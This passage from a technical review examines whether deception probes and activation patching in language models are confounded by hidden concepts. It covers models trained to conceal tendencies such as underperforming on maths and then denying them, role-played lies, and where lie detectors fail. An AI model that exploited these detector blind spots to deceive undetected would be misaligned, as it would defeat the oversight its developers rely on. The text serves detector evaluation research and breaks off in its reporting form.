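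Von Klinski and colleagues conclude only that further confounding concepts probably remain. The follow-up question may be one source of confounding. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) developed this probe at the UK AI Security Institute. In *Did you lie?*, they read the activations where the model answers whether it lied. If a model playing a flat-earther calls the Earth round, it has said something false from the character's point of view. Nora's case is different because the prompt only describes her belief and leaves her free to contradict it. The hidden concept may instead be compliance after all, in a form that a rule about brackets doesn't capture.

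Failing one test also doesn't reliably predict failing another. On Llama, the probe with the worst compliance score (0.032) had the best shared-persona score of the earlier probes (0.901), even though the true answer goes against the instructions in both tests. Across the nine earlier probes, the rank correlation between the two scores is −0.18, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few probes. A concept's effect on a probe in one kind of text evidently doesn't always carry over to another.

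### Several kinds of deception

The target may also be more than one concept. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), Natarajan, Jain and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, each from a pair of instructions, one to be honest and one to be dishonest. They varied the wording of the instructions, the facts that followed, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. None of the other three factors accounted for more than 3%.

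They then wrote instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. The standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single replacement reached 0.721, while choosing the best type of probe for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is too optimistic because they chose each probe by its results on the same data. When they split each dataset in two, the best probe on one half was also the best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. In artificial datasets with one type of deception each, the matching probe was among the top three for 8 of the 16 types, compared with 3 expected by chance. The types seem to differ, but many of the probes gave very similar scores, so 16 types is too many.

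Because the probes depend mostly on the instructions, Natarajan and colleagues infer that they detect an intent to deceive. This inference is weak, since the instruction was the only difference between the honest and dishonest training examples. A probe that only recognised the wording of the instruction would depend on the instruction just as much.

One example from Natarajan and colleagues points to a hidden concept like the one in the persona data. A model plays a Boeing spokesperson with orders to protect the company, and an executive asks whether Boeing knew about faults in the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may treat the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The standard probe's AUROC was 0.374 on the dataset with this example.

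A lie-detection probe may also be responding to the wording of an answer rather than to the lie. Liars' Bench, a large collection of lies and honest answers from four open models, includes a set in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested five kinds of probe on these denials with Mistral Small 3.1. All had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, but a probe trained on part of the same dataset reached about 0.95. The higher score could mean that the activations contain a clear sign of the lie that the other probes missed, or that the probe trained on this dataset learned the wording of the denials.

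*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives almost the same score without reading any activations. The check has an AUROC of 0.916 on the Llama version of this set, where 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge and few of the honest answers are. A probe trained within the dataset may do little more than this check.

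To rule out wording as the explanation, the researchers compared only answers with the exact text "I do not know the answer." On Llama, 78 of these were lies and 112 were honest. Three directions built from honest and deceptive role-play separated the two groups no better than random directions. The researchers also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. It separated lies from honest denials on two models, narrowly on a third and not on the fourth. This is better evidence that a model's activations reveal whether it knows the answer it denies knowing. But the lies and honest denials still answered different questions, so the hidden concept could be the topic.

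### Whether a role-played falsehood is a lie

All the conclusions so far about the persona data depend on counting the flat-earther's answers as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues defend this on safety grounds, since a user gets the same false information whatever the model's reason for giving it. If answers were judged by the persona's beliefs instead, the labels would be reversed, with the true answer counted as insincere. The "Did you lie?" probe's 0.171 on Gemma 4 would become 1 − 0.171 = 0.829, which would be fairly good evidence that the probe detects insincerity relative to the persona's beliefs.

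Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think it is unclear whether role-play counts as deception. An actor says false things without trying to fool anyone, and a model may treat a prompt about a secret service agent as an exercise in fiction. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered such a prompt with stage directions between the lines of dialogue. Telling the model to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. But when a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to persuade Gemini otherwise. They concluded that the prompt had changed its belief, which would make a false statement about its identity a mistake rather than a lie.

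*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) goes further and argues that a chatbot is always playing a role and has no true voice beneath it. On that view, the default assistant is one more character, and its beliefs are no more the model's own than any other character's. A developer can still choose the assistant's beliefs as the standard, as von Klinski and colleagues do, because they are the beliefs users are supposed to get.

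Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used truth probes to test whether adopting a persona changes what a model internally treats as true. The personas were 15 historical characters, such as Darwin. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, training Llama 3.3 70B to play a character raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Scores rose much more in models with emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model broadly malicious. On Llama, the scores of false statements about historical evils rose by 0.28, and the model defended its false claims 56% of the time when challenged, compared with 14% after training to play a character.

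This suggests that role-play mostly changes what a model says. But the measurement relies on probes trained on true and false statements. The first probe in the table was trained in much the same way, and it did little better than chance on personas. Sturgeon and colleagues read the activations differently, but they caution that their probes may track something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear. The behavioural results don't have this weakness, and they agree with the probes about which kind of training changes the model more deeply.

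### What a developer may claim

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about a model's beliefs, such as at least 95% certainty that the model does not believe it has some hidden goal. The weak hope is that a detector adds useful evidence to an audit, even if it responds only to something correlated with lying. They conclude that current methods cannot achieve the strong hope, but that the weak one remains plausible.

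The paper's main evidence comes from models trained to hide something, such as a tendency to do badly on maths questions. The test included only cases in which the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was denying. The "Did you lie?" probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, was 0.81 for lies told on instruction and 0.65 for these trained lies. The score of a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Good results on instructed lies are therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect the more worrying lies that a model learns in training.

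A developer could reasonably claim that, on Llama 3.3 70B in single exchanges about simple facts, the new probe ranks answers that contradict the default assistant's beliefs below those that agree with them. The developer could add that this held when the persona, the likelihood of the answer and a formatting rule all favoured the false answer. The evidence doesn't cover omissions, misleading truths or long conversations, and von Klinski and colleagues tested no model with more than 70 billion parameters.

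A good ranking also doesn't make individual flags reliable. An earlier team reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues found an error in how the team set the threshold, and the corrected figure was 73.2%. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are lies. The probe would catch about 73 of them and also flag 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only about 7% of its flags would be correct. That may be good enough to decide which conversations a person or another model should read. But if the probe flags nothing, a developer can't conclude that the model is honest, because the model may be telling lies of a kind the probe can't detect.

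## Activation patching: what an intervention rules out and what it leaves open

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations during a run on one prompt with activations from a run on another, whereas a probe only reads them. The later layers then process the new values. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which activations from "The Eiffel Tower is in" are patched into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the patched part of the model matters for recalling where landmarks are.

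Nothing can confound the effect of the edit itself, because the patched and unpatched runs use the same prompt and weights and differ only in the values that the researcher overwrote. This is tighter control than in a randomised trial, which balances other factors only on average. But researchers usually want to claim that the edit changed a particular concept, and the saved activations may differ from the overwritten ones in several concepts. Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction. If editing a layer changes how often a model refuses requests, we may conclude that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that we have found the refusal mechanism.

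### A circuit for choosing between two names

The best-known case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model assigns the indirect object a higher probability than the repeated name (here, John) in 99.3% of such sentences. Its logit (the score from which the model computes a probability) is higher by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

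Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to attention heads, the components that move information from one word's position to another's. They replaced a head's output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and let the change reach only chosen later parts of the model. Working backwards from the answer, they found a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps are:

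1. Some heads detect that John has already appeared, and where.
2. The S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers attention away from John.
3. The name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The S-inhibition heads send both the repeated name and its position, and the position has the larger effect. The concept in this finding is therefore whether the repeated name came first or second.

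When the researchers replaced every head outside the circuit with its average value, the logit gap fell by only 13%. They also tested a prediction based on the circuit. If the model relies on detecting repeated names, adding a sentence that repeats Mary should make it wrongly choose John more often. The model ranked John above Mary 23% of the time with that sentence, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated John.

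Knocking out all the name mover heads at once reduced the gap by only 5%, because backup heads took over their function. A small effect from an edit is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing in normal use. The circuit is also incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for the worst case and found sets of heads whose removal from both the circuit and the full model made their gaps differ by up to 87% of the original gap.

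### How a patch can open an unused pathway

A concept may occupy only one direction in a component's activations, so researchers also patch single directions. Let v be a direction of length 1, and let p₁ and p₂ be the positions of the first and second prompts' activations along it. The patch changes the second prompt's activations to

activations + (p₁ − p₂) × v

Patching along a direction v changes the output as intended only if the two prompts differ along v and moving along v affects the output. Makelov and colleagues show that v can get these two properties from unrelated sources. Their toy network copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first unit varies with x but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only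 the third carries x to the output.

Now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2:

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) for the first input and (1, 0, 1) for the second.
2. Their positions along v are 5/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. The patch adds 4/√2 × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

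The network now gives exactly the output for input 5, although the unit that normally carries the number still holds 1. The difference between the inputs came from the first unit, but the second unit produced the effect on the output. If we instead copy both units from the first input, the hidden values are (5, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the name task, in the layer 8 MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. It sits between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, and Wang and colleagues had found that knocking out any single MLP after the first did little harm. This MLP computes 3,072 numbers and then compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations cannot affect anything later.

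They found a direction for name position using distributed alignment search, which trains a direction until patching it has the desired effect on the output. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the order of the names in the first clause. The table gives results on names and sentence templates that were not used in the search. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

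| Patched part | Reduction in logit gap | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

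The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the compression discards for the MLP, and the part that the name movers do not read for the residual stream.

Patching the trained direction in the MLP removed almost half of the logit gap, while patching the whole MLP slightly widened it. Most of the direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, which has no effect on its own. In an earlier forum post, *An interpretability illusion for activation patching*, the same three researchers report that the effect also disappears when they patch the plane spanned by the connected and disconnected parts, as it does in the toy network.

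The MLP might still contain two sets of directions that both carry name position and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this, but they consider it unlikely. When they replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and searched again, they found a direction with an even stronger effect. So the existence of such a direction seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network rather than on anything it has learned.

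The direction in the residual stream held up much better. Removing its disconnected part barely weakened its effect, and everything earlier layers compute at that position has to pass through the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching there and checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the output.

### Whether it is an illusion

Several developers of distributed alignment search objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that activations naturally vary in dimensions that later layers ignore, so even a good direction will often have a disconnected part. As evidence, they apply the test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees is correct. Its connected part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 along it gives an output of only 1.8.

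That calculation leaves the vector shorter than 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling it would make the discrepancy larger, but we calculate the opposite. At length 1, the connected part is (0, 2, 1)/√5. The inputs differ along it by 4/√5, and each unit of movement changes the output by √5, so the output rises by 4 to the correct value of 5. The illusory direction passes the test too, because with only one output, every direction that affects it has the same connected part after rescaling. The toy network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. In GPT-2, the connected part can point in many different directions, and the test did distinguish the MLP from the residual stream.

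Wu and colleagues also regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find any structure, and they have seen figures around 85% in their own work on another model. They add that a logit gap can halve without any real change in behaviour, as when a probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is true in general, but GPT-2 starts with an average gap of about 3.5 in this experiment. Removing 46.7% of that gap lowers the odds from about 33 to 1 to about 6.5 to 1, which is a large effect for one component.

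Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that changed a model's answer about a fact, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may do no more than make the model give one particular answer.

The two sides mostly agree about the measurements. Wu and colleagues reran the name task and found similar figures, 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. The forum post concedes that "illusion" may be a judgement call. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. The two sides still disagree about whether a pathway that the model could use, but normally doesn't, counts as part of the explanation. A claim about safety, such as which direction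 a model relies on when it refuses a request, depends on what the model normally uses.

### How strong an overlapping concept would have to be

Even a direction that the model normally uses may overlap with the direction of a hidden concept. None of these papers calculates how strong that concept would have to be to explain the result, but simple geometry gives a bound.

Let h be the hidden concept's direction, also of length 1, and let c be the cosine between h and v. Moving the activations one unit along v also moves them c units along h. Suppose that the model responds linearly and that the hidden concept changes the output by e for each unit along h. It then contributes c × e to the edit's total effect, E. To account for all of that effect, it needs

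e = E/c

Random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d. With 4,096 dimensions this is 1/64, so an unrelated concept would have to be 64 times as strong per unit as the edit. At a cosine of c = 0.7, it only has to be 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as strong. Trained directions can have a cosine that high, as with the service and food directions in Klein's restaurant reviews. Matching the prompts on the hidden concept does not prevent the problem, because moving along v still moves the activations along h.

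In the toy network, the illusory direction has a cosine of 1/√2 with the second unit, and a unit edit along it changes the output by 2/√2 = 1.41. The bound gives 1.41/0.71 = 2, which is the second unit's weight. But this unit is always zero on ordinary inputs, so a researcher who judged its strength from ordinary data would conclude that it had no effect. Benchmarks for this bound therefore have to come from other edits.

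A small overlap is also less reassuring when there are many hidden concepts. If 64 unrelated concepts each have a cosine of 1/64 with v and push the output the same way, each needs an effect of only E. In a related calculation for GPT-2, Makelov and colleagues find that the three main name mover heads read 192 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions, and that a random direction has on average about √(192/768) = 0.5 of its length in those dimensions.

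The largest effect that any direction could have also limits the possible explanations. In a linear approximation, this is the effect of moving along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. Makelov and colleagues calculated the gradient for the name movers' attention and found that it had a cosine of 0.78 with the trained direction in the residual stream. A unit edit along the trained direction therefore has 78% of the largest possible effect on attention. No concept can have a larger effect per unit than the gradient, so a single hidden concept would need a cosine of at least 0.78 with the trained direction to account for the whole effect. A random direction would have a cosine of about 0.04 with it.

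### Where nonlinearity breaks the bound

The bound can greatly overstate how strong a hidden concept must be when the concept acts like a switch. Suppose the output changes by E as soon as the activations move 1/64 of a unit along h, and further movement has no effect. An edit with an overlap of 1/64 then produces the full change, so the concept accounts for the whole result. But moving a full unit along h still changes the output by only E, while the bound requires 64E.

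Concepts can also interact. If two concepts affect the output only when both are present, there is no unique way to divide the effect between them. Effects also fail to add up for the backup heads, which become important only after the name movers are removed. Researchers can detect some interactions by repeating an edit at several sizes and in both directions. If the effect is not roughly proportional to the size of the edit, E/c is a poor guide. Even if it is proportional, the bound may not hold, because a small range of edits may miss an abrupt change at larger sizes.

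### When only the treatment is randomised

Medical researchers have a related problem when they study how a treatment works. Suppose a trial randomly assigns a blood pressure drug and finds that it prevents strokes. To estimate how much of the benefit comes from lower blood pressure, researchers need to know how blood pressure (the mediator) affects strokes. The trial didn't randomise blood pressure, so diet, for example, could confound that estimate.

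*Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron–Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (Zhang and Ding, 2022) extends Cinelli and Hazlett's partial R² method to mediation analysis. A hidden factor cannot reduce the estimated effect to zero if the share of remaining variance it explains in each of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome is below the paper's robustness value. Randomising the treatment sets the share for the treatment to zero but does not limit the shares for the mediator and the outcome.

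An interpretability study can have the same weakness. Suppose researchers randomly add a polite phrase to requests, read a politeness probe, and use regression to estimate how much of the phrase's effect on refusals passes through the probe's direction. Because only the phrase is randomised, a hidden concept that affects both the probe score and the refusals could confound the estimate.

Patching avoids this confounding by setting the mediator directly. The researcher can run the model on the original request while giving a component the activations it would have had for the polite one. A drug trial can't do the equivalent, because it can't withhold the drug from a patient and still produce exactly the blood pressure the drug would have caused. With patching, researchers can therefore compute the effect that runs through a whole component instead of estimating it by regression. Confounding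 becomes a concern again when they divide that effect among concepts, because the polite phrase may also change the activations for length, formality or the apparent age of the user.

### Sampling error and the choice of intervention

Separately, an average patching effect has a margin of error. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) proposes intervals that remain valid even if researchers check the results repeatedly and stop when they like them. Asiaee applied them to circuits of 3 to 13 heads for the name task. Each test copied a circuit's activations from an intact sentence into a corrupted one and measured how much of the original logit gap returned, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

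The averages were between 0.959 and 0.972. For the 13-head circuit, 102 tests were enough to show with 95% confidence that the average was at least 0.90, and 357 were enough for 0.95. A simpler kind of interval needed 1,875 tests for 0.90 and had not reached 0.95 after 2,000. But three name mover heads alone scored 0.964, so even a very precise score is little evidence of which other heads belong in the circuit. Asiaee likewise writes that his method addresses estimation, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

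The score also depends on the intervention. In another experiment, Asiaee compared a classifier of handwritten digits with simplified versions of it while swapping some of their hidden units' values between two images. The best version agreed with the original 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped. At 50%, agreement fell to 68.9%. More tests would not close this gap, because the two figures measure agreement under different interventions.

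Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined how much the circuits themselves change. They used fast, approximate methods to find circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

When Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts, the average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their connections. The overlap was 0.790 with newly generated prompts and 0.799 with paraphrased ones, although the paraphrasing test covered only two of the three tasks. They tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

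Some of this variation is real, because even the exact effect of each connection often had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. The approximate methods raised the standard deviation above the mean.

Changing the method made an even larger difference. In one task, the model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one given. Two variants of the same method found circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model that disagreed with the full model 19% and 20% of the time. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections, and their overlap of 0.086 implies that they shared only three. As with Klein's probes, similar performance did not mean that the methods had found the same thing.

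Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits don't prove that several explanations fit the data, because some of the instability may come from small samples or poor approximations. Stable circuits don't prove that only one explanation fits, either. In the toy network, patching along the illusory direction gives exactly the intended output for every pair of inputs. Using Asiaee's intervals, one would quickly certify a near-perfect score, and resampling the inputs would not change it. Copying the first two units together leaves the output unchanged, which reveals the problem with a single pair of inputs.

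## How to report the strength a hidden concept would need

A bound on hidden concepts applies to a particular causal claim, and interpretability papers often leave that claim's assumptions unstated. In statistics, identification assumptions are the conditions under which data can establish a causal effect. One is that patching a direction doesn't open a pathway the model doesn't normally use. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu (2026) audited published papers to find out how often authors state these assumptions.

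### Ten papers and thirty abstracts

Lin and Liu chose ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, probing and causal abstraction (matching parts of a network to the steps of a simple algorithm). One person judged each paper on four dimensions. Two people then independently judged 30 papers on the same dimensions. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree.

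| Dimension | Result for the ten papers | Agreement on the 30 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim in the abstract | 2 explicit, 8 implied, none with a stated basis | 80% | 0.56 |
| Identification assumptions in the text | 0 in their own section, 6 in part, 4 absent | 57% | 0.26 |
| Test of an assumption | 0 full, 3 partial, 7 absent | 77% | 0.52 |
| Validation score used in place of an assumption | 5 yes, 3 partly, 2 no | 77% | 0.43 |

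The last dimension is whether a paper treats, for example, how well a circuit reproduces a model's behaviour as evidence that the model uses that circuit. Only two of the ten papers distinguished between these, and both are about the failures of such methods. Of the 30 papers, either 19 or 26 treated one as evidence of the other, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

The two coders agreed about stated assumptions in 17 of the 30 cases. From the published kappa, we calculate that they would have agreed in about 13 by chance. Lin and Liu take this low agreement as further support for their proposal, because it suggests that readers can't tell whether an informal remark about limitations counts as an assumption. It could equally mean that the coding rules are vague.

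None of the 30 papers received credit for a section on identification assumptions, but this means little because the coders saw only the title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, and an abstract has no sections. The evidence from full texts comes from ten papers, which Lin and Liu selected deliberately. Even in a random sample of ten, finding no such section would be compatible with up to 26% of all papers having one, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lin and Liu acknowledge that the audit can't estimate how common the problem is.

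The audit also seems too harsh on the paper about GPT-2's name-completion circuit. The audit records no test of an assumption in that paper, and Lin and Liu write that the paper never engaged with the possibility of parallel pathways. But its researchers discovered the backup heads and searched for cases where their circuit differed most from the full model. They tested whether the circuit was complete, though they didn't label completeness as an assumption. The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the audit's counts, because readers can't check a causal claim if they don't know what it depends on.

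### The disclosure norm and three objections

Lin and Liu ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the claim is about cause or only association.
2. Name the strategy that supports a causal claim, such as activation patching.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of the finding that would count against it.
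5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

They also offer templates for four methods, which authors can fill in. For patching, the assumptions are that the chosen components carry all the relevant pathways, that patching opens no dormant ones, and that the output measure captures the behaviour. For sparse autoencoders, authors must assume that the features are the model's own units and don't split into simpler ones. That assumption is doubtful because a study they cite found that about a third of the features in a large autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. For causal abstraction, the assumption is that the search finds a real match instead of creating one. When researchers probe for a concept and then delete it, they assume that the deletion removes all of it. If behaviour doesn't change, the concept may be spread more widely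 than they thought.

One objection is that interpretability is engineering and doesn't need the standards of causal science. Lin and Liu reply that authors can avoid the requirement by describing their results without causal language. Another objection is that formal rules are premature. They answer that the norm doesn't prescribe a particular theory of causation and covers only what the authors' own interventions already require. Others may worry that authors will paste in standard wording. Lin and Liu suggest guidance to help reviewers recognise it, but this is a weak answer, given what happened when medical researchers adopted the E-value.

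### How researchers came to use E-values

Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, found 87 papers published by the end of 2018 that reported a total of 516 E-values for original data. Only 14 papers concluded that confounding probably threatened any of their main findings, and only seven of those 14 named a possible confounder. Most authors calculated how strong a hidden factor would need to be and then decided that none was a likely threat.

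*Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* argues that automatic calculation may give researchers an excuse not to think seriously about confounding. It also objects that an E-value adds no information because it rises almost linearly with the effect estimate. For risk ratios of 2 or more, the E-value is indeed close to twice the ratio, minus 0.5. A ratio of 3 gives 5.5 by this approximation and 5.45 by the exact formula. The E-value does convert the estimate into the strength a confounder would need to explain it away, but this helps only if someone compares that strength with known factors.

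Replying to Blum and colleagues in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) agree that some authors misuse the measure, and they call for reporting guidelines. They also point out that 52 of the 69 comparison papers, which came from the same journals but did not report E-values, did not discuss unmeasured confounding. But Blum and colleagues have a point too, because most authors who did report E-values declared the problem solved.

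### Cut-offs that almost any effect can pass

The critics also wrote that no general rule can determine which E-value is too small, but some papers now use a fixed threshold. Lian, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Climate-resilient electric vehicle charging infrastructure for sustainable cities*, estimated how weather affects faults in charging posts. They state that an E-value above 1.2 is generally regarded as showing good resistance to hidden confounding, and they describe the effect of extreme heat, with an E-value of 1.23, as fairly robust. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* gives 1.25 as the threshold usually quoted for potentially causal effects.

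We can convert these cut-offs back into risk ratios by dividing the square of the E-value by one less than twice the E-value. A cut-off of 1.2 corresponds to a risk ratio of 1.44/1.4 = 1.03, and 1.25 corresponds to 1.04, so an exposure that raises the risk by 4.2% passes both. In the charging study, the hot and cooler days still differed noticeably on a measured variable after adjustment, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that operators may inspect posts or reduce their power in hot weather, so it is easy to imagine a hidden factor of strength 1.23.

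The cut-offs would do no better in interpretability. The standard evaluation-awareness probe barely distinguished tests from real prompts when all the prompts had benchmark format, but its E-value of 1.26 passes both cut-offs.

*Clinical effects of glucagon-like peptide-1 receptor agonist in type 2 diabetes* lists its modest E-values as a limitation, not as reassurance, and warns that they are not evidence of causality.

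Asking a language model to make the judgement doesn't settle it either. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of 11 associations from medical studies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini calculated every E-value correctly, while DeepSeek was off by up to 0.23. The models then rated hidden confounding as an unlikely, possible or highly likely explanation for each association, and all four agreed on only five of the 11.

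For an association between smoking and a lung disease with an E-value of 3.69, ChatGPT and Claude answered "unlikely", while Gemini and DeepSeek answered "possibly". DeepSeek answered "possibly" every time. ChatGPT and Gemini also gave different answers for two associations with nearly the same E-value, 1.32 and 1.325. That may be sensible, since the associations came from different fields with different likely confounders. The studies' conclusions were more confident than the models' answers. The smoking study regarded confounding strong enough to remove its associations as not very plausible, even for one with an E-value of 1.83, for which all four models answered "possibly".

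### Replacing the threshold with a probability

A Bayesian analysis makes this judgement explicit. Before seeing the result, the user states how likely different strengths of confounding are (a prior), and the method combines this prior with the data. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (Costa, 2026) models the observed risk ratio as the true ratio multiplied by a distortion Γ, with some sampling error. This Γ differs from Rosenbaum's Γ for matched pairs, which limits the odds within a pair.

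The user has to supply one prior for the true effect and another for Γ. Costa's main prior for Γ is half of a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with a spread of 0.5. Under this prior, the distortion has about a one in two chance of being above 1.4 and about a one in six chance of being above 2. The data can't separate the true effect from the distortion, so the answer depends on the priors, as Costa acknowledges.

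Costa applied the method to the same 11 associations. The estimated probability that confounding could explain the result was 0.4% for a study of industrial pollutants and high blood pressure, and 58% for the weakest association with back pain. We get the same two figures by calculating how often Γ exceeds each E-value under its prior alone, so the data seem to have contributed little beyond setting the threshold.

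That threshold is also wrong. Costa asks whether Γ exceeds the E-value, but a Γ equal to the observed ratio already removes the whole effect, because dividing the ratio by itself gives 1. The E-value is the strength that each of the hidden factor's two links needs, not the distortion they produce together. In the pollutant study, the observed ratio is 2.41, and under the same prior the probability that Γ exceeds it is 8%, not 0.4%. The probability is 0.04% with the narrowest prior Costa tried (a spread of 0.25) and 38% with the widest (a spread of 1).

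For a probe, a researcher could base the prior on how strongly measured nuisance concepts have distorted similar probes. A prior borrowed from medicine would be badly misleading. In the evaluation-awareness data, for example, format could account for a ratio of 339, and Costa's main prior assigns a probability of less than one in 10³⁰ to a distortion that large. A prior for probes would have to allow for datasets in which a hidden concept coincides completely with the target.

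### Negative controls

A negative control repeats an analysis where the supposed cause can't be at work. If the effect still appears, it must have another source. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from an example in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of regions tested.

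The equivalent for a language model is a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on many random networks and calculates

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied this test with 100 random networks in three experiments:

- Probes for whether a film review is positive beat random guessing at every layer of the language model BERT. At no layer was the trained network significantly better than the random ones.
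- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers. Much of this information is already in the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.
- Probes for the location of places explained about 45% of the variance in coordinates from those initial numbers alone. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the later trained layers did significantly better than random ones.

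When researchers pick the best of several layers, they need to allow for that choice. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or 0.0099. A standard correction for testing 12 layers requires p to be at most 0.05/12, or 0.0042, which would take at least 239 networks. Researchers need fewer networks if they also pick the best layer for each random network and compare the best scores.

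The type of control also has to suit the claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to random weights that take less compute, including randomly rotating the activations. This rotation would be a useless test of an ordinary linear probe, because the probe's weights can rotate to match and its accuracy would stay the same. Rotation is better suited to claims about individual neurons.

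In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control for probes, called a control task. They keep the trained model but replace each word's real label with a random one that stays the same wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity may itself have learned the task instead of reading the answer from the model.

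Neither control can rule out a hidden concept that the model has learned. A random network doesn't represent compliance with instructions, so a lie-detection probe that actually detects compliance would pass the random-network test. It would also do better on the real labels than on random ones. Ruling out such a concept requires examples where the concept is present but the target is absent, such as the harmless rewrites that kept the phrasing of harmful prompts.

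### A reporting form

The bounds and controls answer different questions, so a paper should report them together. We propose a form with seven lines:

1. **Claim.** State whether the claim is that a score measures a concept, that an output depends on one, or that an internal direction drives behaviour.
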